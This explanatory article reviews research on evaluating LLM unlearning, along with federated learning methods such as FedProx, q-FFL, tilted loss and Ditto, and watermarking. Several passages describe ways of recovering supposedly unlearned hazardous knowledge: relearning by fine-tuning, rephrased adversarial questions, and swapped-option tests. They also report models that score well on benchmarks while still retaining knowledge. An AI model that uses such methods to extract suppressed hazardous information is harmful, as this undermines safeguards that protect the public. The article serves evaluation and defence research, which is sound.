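These drops are hard to interpret because the main results don't include the original model's score on paired questions. That model also changes its answers when two questions are asked together. In one printed example, it explains Euler's theorem in quite different words when the question comes second than when it is asked alone, which would lower its score even though it has unlearned nothing. Some of the reported damage may therefore come from the pairing itself. Pairing lowered the score for every method and dataset, but by very different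 amounts. On TOFU, gradient ascent fell only from 0.32 to 0.31, while the other methods fell much more.

In the swapped-option test, Hu and colleagues replaced a wrong option with a random keyword from the unlearning data. On WMDP, RMU's accuracy on general questions fell from 0.610 to 0.497, while accuracy barely changed for gradient ascent (0.578 to 0.585) and negative preference optimization (0.575 to 0.568). The researchers suggest that gradient methods make the hazardous terms so improbable that the model rejects them more easily as answers. The weakness Thaker and colleagues found is thus specific to RMU and perhaps similar methods. It was also milder with varied keywords than with "SARS-CoV-2".

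For relearning, BLUR supplies fine-tuning text at three levels of relevance. For RWKU, these are text on films and celebrities loosely related to the people to forget, text on car brands, and "Lorem ipsum" filler. The scores after gradient ascent measure how much of the original model's answers to the forget questions came back:

| Benchmark | Before relearning | Most relevant text | Less relevant text | Filler |
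|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| WMDP | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| RWKU | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |

On RWKU, filler lowered the score for all three methods Hu and colleagues tested, which contradicts their claim that relearning improved the score for every dataset and method, even with barely relevant text. After negative preference optimization, the text on car brands restored slightly more than the text on celebrities. More relevant text usually restored more, but Yoon and colleagues' objection about unequal training time applies to these comparisons too.

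### Evaluation studies from 2026

Later studies by other groups also find that models can score well on unlearning benchmarks and still retain the information. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft used four methods to try to remove information about two TOFU authors from a three-billion-weight Llama model. The methods scored between 0.765 and 0.999 out of 1 on forget quality, TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model. A second model then strategically rephrased the questions and kept revising the attempts that failed. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses counted as leaks, compared with 87.5% for a model that had not undergone unlearning.

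The leak rates probably overstate what the models remembered. There were only 40 questions, and an automated judge counted a response as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A human checker agreed with the judge in seven of ten cases. In one case where they disagreed, the model had said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge gave the response 0.739. Some correct answers are also easy to guess. In the study's main example, a model with a forget quality of 0.999 correctly said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might infer from his name. Another model correctly said that he had won the Prix Goncourt, which is much better evidence that it remembered him. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often a model that had never been trained on information about the authors would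 "leak", so we can't tell how much of the 72.8% is guesswork.

Anthropic examined 23 unlearned models in November 2026, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report. When the researchers removed the lettered options from WMDP's cybersecurity questions and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, 14 of the models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. In some models, cybersecurity text acted as a trigger that disrupted the model's processing, and those models had the most convincing scores on the standard test. Such a trigger would also explain RMU's trouble with swapped options.

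TRIAGE examines the damage to neighboring knowledge. It divides test material into what the model should forget, related material it should keep, and general text. For each, it measures how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the model's loss to its weights. It tests 12 unlearning methods. On an eight-billion-weight Llama model, RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP by 48% of its original value, but also reduced accuracy in virology, college biology and computer security by 28% of its original value. With direct preference optimization, the sensitivity changed more than twice as much for related material as for the material to be forgotten, while accuracy on the related material fell by only 6.6%.

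The internal measure and the accuracy scores both estimate how well each method confined damage to the target, but their estimates were essentially uncorrelated across the 12 methods. The internal measure detects either damage that the questions miss or changes that don't matter. The creators leave open which is true, since no one knows where in a model a piece of knowledge is stored. The accuracy scores alone are enough to support BLUR's premise that a retain set should include material close to the target.

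### The case for controlling outputs

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Thaker's position paper. They agree that unlearning needs formal guarantees, but would attach them to a model's answers and stop using the retrained model as the standard. The developer chooses a test that each answer passes or fails, such as whether it states the true fact, and two numbers, α and β. An unlearned model must satisfy

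P(pass | question about retained knowledge) ≥ 1 − α

P(fail | question about the unlearning data) ≥ β

With α at 0.05 and β at 0.99, the model still answers at least 95% of ordinary questions correctly and reveals the unlearned facts at most 1% of the time. The developer can use any method to reach these levels, including fine-tuning or filtering, and estimates both rates from a sample of questions.

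Their best argument is that retraining may not prevent the harm. Developers trained an image generator on openly licensed pictures, with none of SpongeBob, and it still drew him on request. There was nothing to unlearn, yet the copyright holder would still have a complaint. They also point out that a dishonest company could forge a training record to show that it never used someone's data.

A further, weaker argument is that weights close to a retrained model's guarantee little, because small changes to the weights can greatly alter a model's behavior. This applies to methods that only aim for nearby weights, but not to the formal guarantee borrowed from differential privacy. That guarantee requires unlearning to produce nearly the same distribution of models as retraining, so the distribution of answers is nearly the same too.

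Alkhatib and colleagues concede that data-protection law mainly regulates the use of data, so controlling answers may not satisfy it. They also leave it to other research to protect against people who have the model's weights. For a model behind an interface, their proposal provides the guarantee that the 2024 guardrail study lacked. But the guarantee holds only if users' questions resemble the sample, and adversaries choose questions that don't. Ordinary users can also ask questions unlike the sample. For example, a prompt about Abilov and Ampomah together belongs to neither of the two groups of questions in the definition, so a developer would have to sample such mixed questions and decide what counts as a good answer.

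## Federated learning, robustness and watermarking

Before she worked on unlearning, Smith studied federated learning, where a good average score can also mislead. The shared model may do well on average and still fail for some of the phones, sensors or hospitals that helped train it. Innovators Under 35 gives the example of voice recognition that fails for speakers with an unfamiliar accent.

Participants differ in hardware as well as data, and sending updates over a network can take far longer than computing them on a device. The usual method, federated averaging or FedAvg, came from Google researchers in 2017. It works in rounds:

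1. The server picks some of the devices and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains the model for a fixed number of passes through its own data.
3. The devices send back their versions, and the server averages them into the next shared model.

More local training between rounds reduces communication. But when the devices' data differ, it also makes their models differ more, and averaging them can produce a poor model. If slow devices miss the deadline, the server usually drops them for that round.

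### CoCoA and MOCHA

Smith's first work on the subject concerned ordinary data centers. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Dual Coordinate Ascent* (Jaggi, Smith and colleagues, 2014) identified communication as the most significant bottleneck in training across machines. It introduced CoCoA, a method that gives each machine a smaller problem to solve with its own data and then combines the solutions. The developer decides how much work the machines do between rounds of communication. *CoCoA* (Smith, Forte and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to more kinds of models and reported speedups of up to 50 times over the best alternatives. The method only handles convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so it covers many linear models but not neural networks.

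Smith, Chiang and colleagues (2017), in *Federated Multi-Task Learning*, adapted CoCoA to networks of phones and sensors. Their method, MOCHA, trains a separate model for each device rather than one shared model, and estimates how the devices are related so that each model also benefits from data on similar devices. The devices update their models, and the server uses those models, without needing the data, to update its estimates of the relationships. A slow device can return an approximate solution. Training still works if devices occasionally drop out, but not if one of them never responds.

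The researchers tested MOCHA on data from 30 people carrying phones, 38 people wearing Google Glass, and 23 roadside sensors. The table gives the average percentage of wrong predictions:

| Data | One shared model | Each device alone | MOCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone users' activity | 2.23 | 1.34 | 0.46 |
| Google Glass wearers' activity | 5.34 | 4.92 | 2.02 |
| Vehicle type | 13.4 | 7.81 | 6.59 |

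On all three datasets, a single shared model did worse than models trained separately on each device. But these tests used simple models on small networks of devices, and MOCHA doesn't work for deep neural networks. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, also criticizes MOCHA for needing every device in every round. This is a little harsh, since the method tolerates occasional absences, but in a large phone network only a small fraction of the devices report to the server each round. Other groups have since developed related methods that do work for neural networks.

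### FedProx

Tian Li, then Smith's doctoral student, led the next four studies. In the first, Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, returned to a single shared model, which could now be a neural network. Their method, FedProx, makes two changes to FedAvg. The server accepts unfinished work from slow devices, and each device k minimizes

F_k(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_t‖²

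Here F_k is the loss on the device's own data, w_t is the model the server sent out at the start of round t, and μ is a number the developer sets. The second term adds a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the device's model and the shared model. With μ at zero and no slow devices, FedProx is the same as FedAvg.

The researchers simulated networks in which up to 90% of the selected devices could not finish their work in time. FedAvg dropped these devices, while FedProx used their partial work. In highly heterogeneous networks, FedProx raised test accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. Accepting unfinished work made training faster and more stable even without the penalty, and the penalty kept some runs from diverging. When every device had similar data, however, FedAvg still performed well after dropping some of them, and the penalty could slow training.

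Li and colleagues also proved that FedProx converges if the devices are not too different. They measure the difference by

B(w)² = average of ‖∇F_k(w)‖² / ‖∇f(w)‖²

where f is the average loss over all devices and ∇ marks the gradient, the direction and strength of each device's pull on the model. If all devices pull the same way with the same strength, B is 1. It grows when they pull in different directions and partly cancel out. The proof covers networks where only some devices take part in each round, but it doesn't show that FedProx needs fewer rounds than ordinary distributed training.

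### Raising the accuracy of the worst-served devices

FedProx makes the shared model better overall but doesn't try to even out its accuracy across devices. For that, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, borrowed an idea from wireless networks, where maximizing total traffic can leave some users with a very poor connection. Their objective, q-FFL, raises each device's loss to a higher power:

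minimize Σ p_k F_k(w)^(q+1) / (q+1)

The weight p_k is usually the device's share of the data. In the gradient, each device's usual contribution is multiplied by F_k^q, so a device with a loss of 4 gets four times the extra weight of a device with a loss of 1 when q is 1, and sixteen times when q is 2. Setting q to 0 gives ordinary training, and when q is very large, only the device with the highest loss matters.

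Across four datasets, q-FFL lowered the variance of accuracy between devices by 45% on average, while average accuracy stayed about the same. Much of that reduction came from the vehicle sensor data, where variance fell by 84%, compared with 27% to 35% on the other three datasets. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of the sensors rose from 43.0% to 69.9%, while accuracy for the best-served tenth fell from 95.7% to 94.0%. On synthetic data, the worst-served tenth gained 12 points, but the overall average fell by nearly two points.

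Developers have to find a suitable q by trial and error, and the values in these tests ranged from 0.001 to 5. "Fair" here means accuracy is similar across devices. It doesn't mean the model treats groups such as men and women equally, unless those groups correspond to different devices.

### The tilted loss

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, developed a more general version that applies to any training data, federated or not. Ordinary training minimizes the mean of the losses f_1 to f_N on N examples. Tilted training minimizes

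(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t · f_i)]

where t can be positive or negative. As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary mean.

Suppose a model has losses of 1, 1 and 4 on three examples, so the mean is 2.00. With t at 1, the exponentials are 2.72, 2.72 and 54.60. Their mean is 20.01, and its logarithm is about 3.00. With t at −1, the exponentials are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.018. Their mean is 0.251, its logarithm is −1.38, and dividing by t gives 1.38. The share of each example in the gradient is proportional to its exponential:

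| t | Tilted loss | Share of each example with loss 1 | Share of the example with loss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.38 | 48.8% | 2.4% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.5% | 90.9% |

A positive t therefore makes training concentrate on the examples with the highest loss, which helps if they come from people the model serves badly. A negative t gives those examples almost no weight, which helps if their loss is high because their labels are wrong.

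To test negative values, the researchers predicted the activity of chemical compounds after replacing some of the training answers with random numbers. They set t to −2. The table shows the prediction error on clean data:

| Method | 20% random answers | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Best specialized method | 1.10 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| Tilted training | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
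| Ordinary training on the clean examples only | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

When the bad examples were random noise, tilted training did nearly as well as training with them removed, until they made up most of the data. If errors are very common and follow a pattern, tilted training may learn the pattern.

Wrong examples and unusual ones can both have a high loss, so a negative t can also discount a minority the model already serves badly. If the groups are known, Li and colleagues can apply a positive t across groups and a negative t within each group. They tried this on HIV data in which one class was 20 times rarer than the other and 30% of the labels were shuffled. Accuracy on the rare class was 24.0% with ordinary training, 56.5% with the best competing method and 77.8% with the two tilts.

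The group expanded the work in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021). *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) examines how well a low tilted loss on training data carries over to new data, which the original paper had left open.

### Ditto

In a federated network, giving more weight to devices with high losses can also help an attacker. A malicious participant can train on false labels, and its high loss then earns it more influence. Defenses that filter out unusual updates have the opposite problem, because they may exclude honest participants with unusual data. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, trace this conflict to differences in the participants' data, which a single model has to reconcile. Their method trains a shared model w* as usual, but each device also trains a personal model v_k by minimizing

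F_k(v_k) + (λ/2)‖v_k − w*‖²

The penalty resembles the one in FedProx, but FedProx's server averages the devices' models into one, while here each device keeps its own. When λ is zero, each device trains its model independently, and as λ grows, the personal models approach the shared one.

For a simple problem in which each device estimates one number, the researchers worked out the best λ. Without attackers it is

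λ* = σ²/(nτ²)

where σ² is the noise in each measurement, n is the number of measurements on a device, and τ² is how much the true values vary between devices. A device should thus rely more on the shared model when its own data is noisy or scarce, and less when the devices have little in common. Attackers lower the best λ further.

Under attack, Ditto was on average about 6 percentage points more accurate than the strongest existing defense. Without attacks, it was 5 points more accurate than tilted training and had about 10% less variance between devices. The table gives accuracy for honest devices on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. In the last column, attackers scale up their updates to dominate the average.

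| Method | No attack | False labels on 50% of devices | Scaled-up updates from 20% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 80.4% | 72.7% | 31.4% |
| Each device alone | 62.8% | 62.7% | 62.0% |
| Tilted training, t = 1 | 80.9% | 56.2% | 29.9% |
| Ditto | 83.4% | 76.2% | 61.3% |

Under the strongest attack, devices did slightly better training alone than with Ditto. The experiments assume that devices can tell whether an attack is strong and choose λ accordingly, which may be difficult in practice. The researchers left the study of backdoors, which make a model misbehave only on certain inputs, to later work. Shengyuan Hu, the second author, later led the relearning study.

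### Watermarks, benchmarks and tuning

Smith's group has also studied watermarks, hidden signals that developers put into a model's text so that software can recognize it. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) conclude that the desirable properties of a watermark also conflict with one another. The design of watermarks is still debated, and *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), which cites the study, argues for using them as a monitoring tool.

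Li, Smith and two colleagues surveyed the field in *Federated Learning: Challenges, Methods, and Future Directions* (2020), which discusses communication bottlenecks and differences in hardware and data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broader survey by other researchers, credits MOCHA with directly addressing slow devices and dropouts. Smith also helped create two benchmarks. LEAF (2018), led by Sebastian Caldas, provides datasets for comparing federated methods, and Motley (2022), led by Shanshan Wu, compares methods that personalize the model.

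Two papers concern the choice of training settings, such as step size. FedEx, a method introduced in a 2021 paper, adjusts these settings during federated training, and a 2023 study led by Kevin Kuo examines how noisy test results affect the choice. *Heterogeneity for the Win* (2021) argues that differences between devices can make it easier to sort their data into clusters with a single round of communication. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) aims to protect groups that developers haven't identified, without preparing for every conceivable worst case. Smith also co-wrote a 2019 paper that made the case for SysML, a new conference on machine learning systems, now called MLSys.

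### What institutions need

In October 2025, Kuo, Yadav and Smith argued in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* that much of the research on federated learning has little to do with what institutions need. They studied networks of organizations such as hospitals and banks, which researchers call cross-silo. These networks are much smaller than the phone networks run by technology companies, and no single company controls them. They interviewed 21 people who work on such projects and compared their concerns with the topics of the 200 most-cited papers on the subject.

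The papers focus on reducing communication and handling differences in data. The people interviewed talked more about organizations that had never heard of federated learning, partners who didn't trust each other, and privacy laws that vary from state to state. One researcher believed a project had failed because the researchers wanted it more than the company did. A platform developer said many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets.

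Eleven of the 21 interviewees described systems already in use. Each of these systems has one trusted coordinator, and contracts set the rules. The partners are usually of similar size, since an organization with a lot of data may not want to help a competitor that has little. Researchers have proposed formulas for valuing each partner's contribution, but only one interviewee had used one in a real project.

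Interviewees who mentioned differences in data often meant that one partner had more data than another, or that one partner called "address" what another called "location". Very few worried that such differences would make the model worse, and those who did rarely mentioned algorithms as a solution. FedProx is well enough known that the interview guide names it as an example of what a software platform might offer, but these answers suggest that such methods have had limited influence on how institutions use federated learning.

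The interviews don't show that the technical problems are unimportant. Only four of the 21 interviewees worked for organizations that own the data. Ten worked for companies or projects that provide platforms, and they may see coordination as the main obstacle because they offer it. An organization that never gets past the contract stage also won't find out whether differences in data would harm its model. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective is mostly American and that most of the applications were in healthcare and finance.

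Three interviewees wanted partners to be able to leave a network and withdraw their contribution. After many rounds of averaging, removing a contribution would usually require retraining from scratch. If each organization trains its own copy and the server merges the copies only once, it can later subtract the copy of any organization that leaves. Kuo, Smith and three colleagues had explored merging for this purpose in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025), seeking the more efficient exact unlearning that Thaker's position paper had called for.
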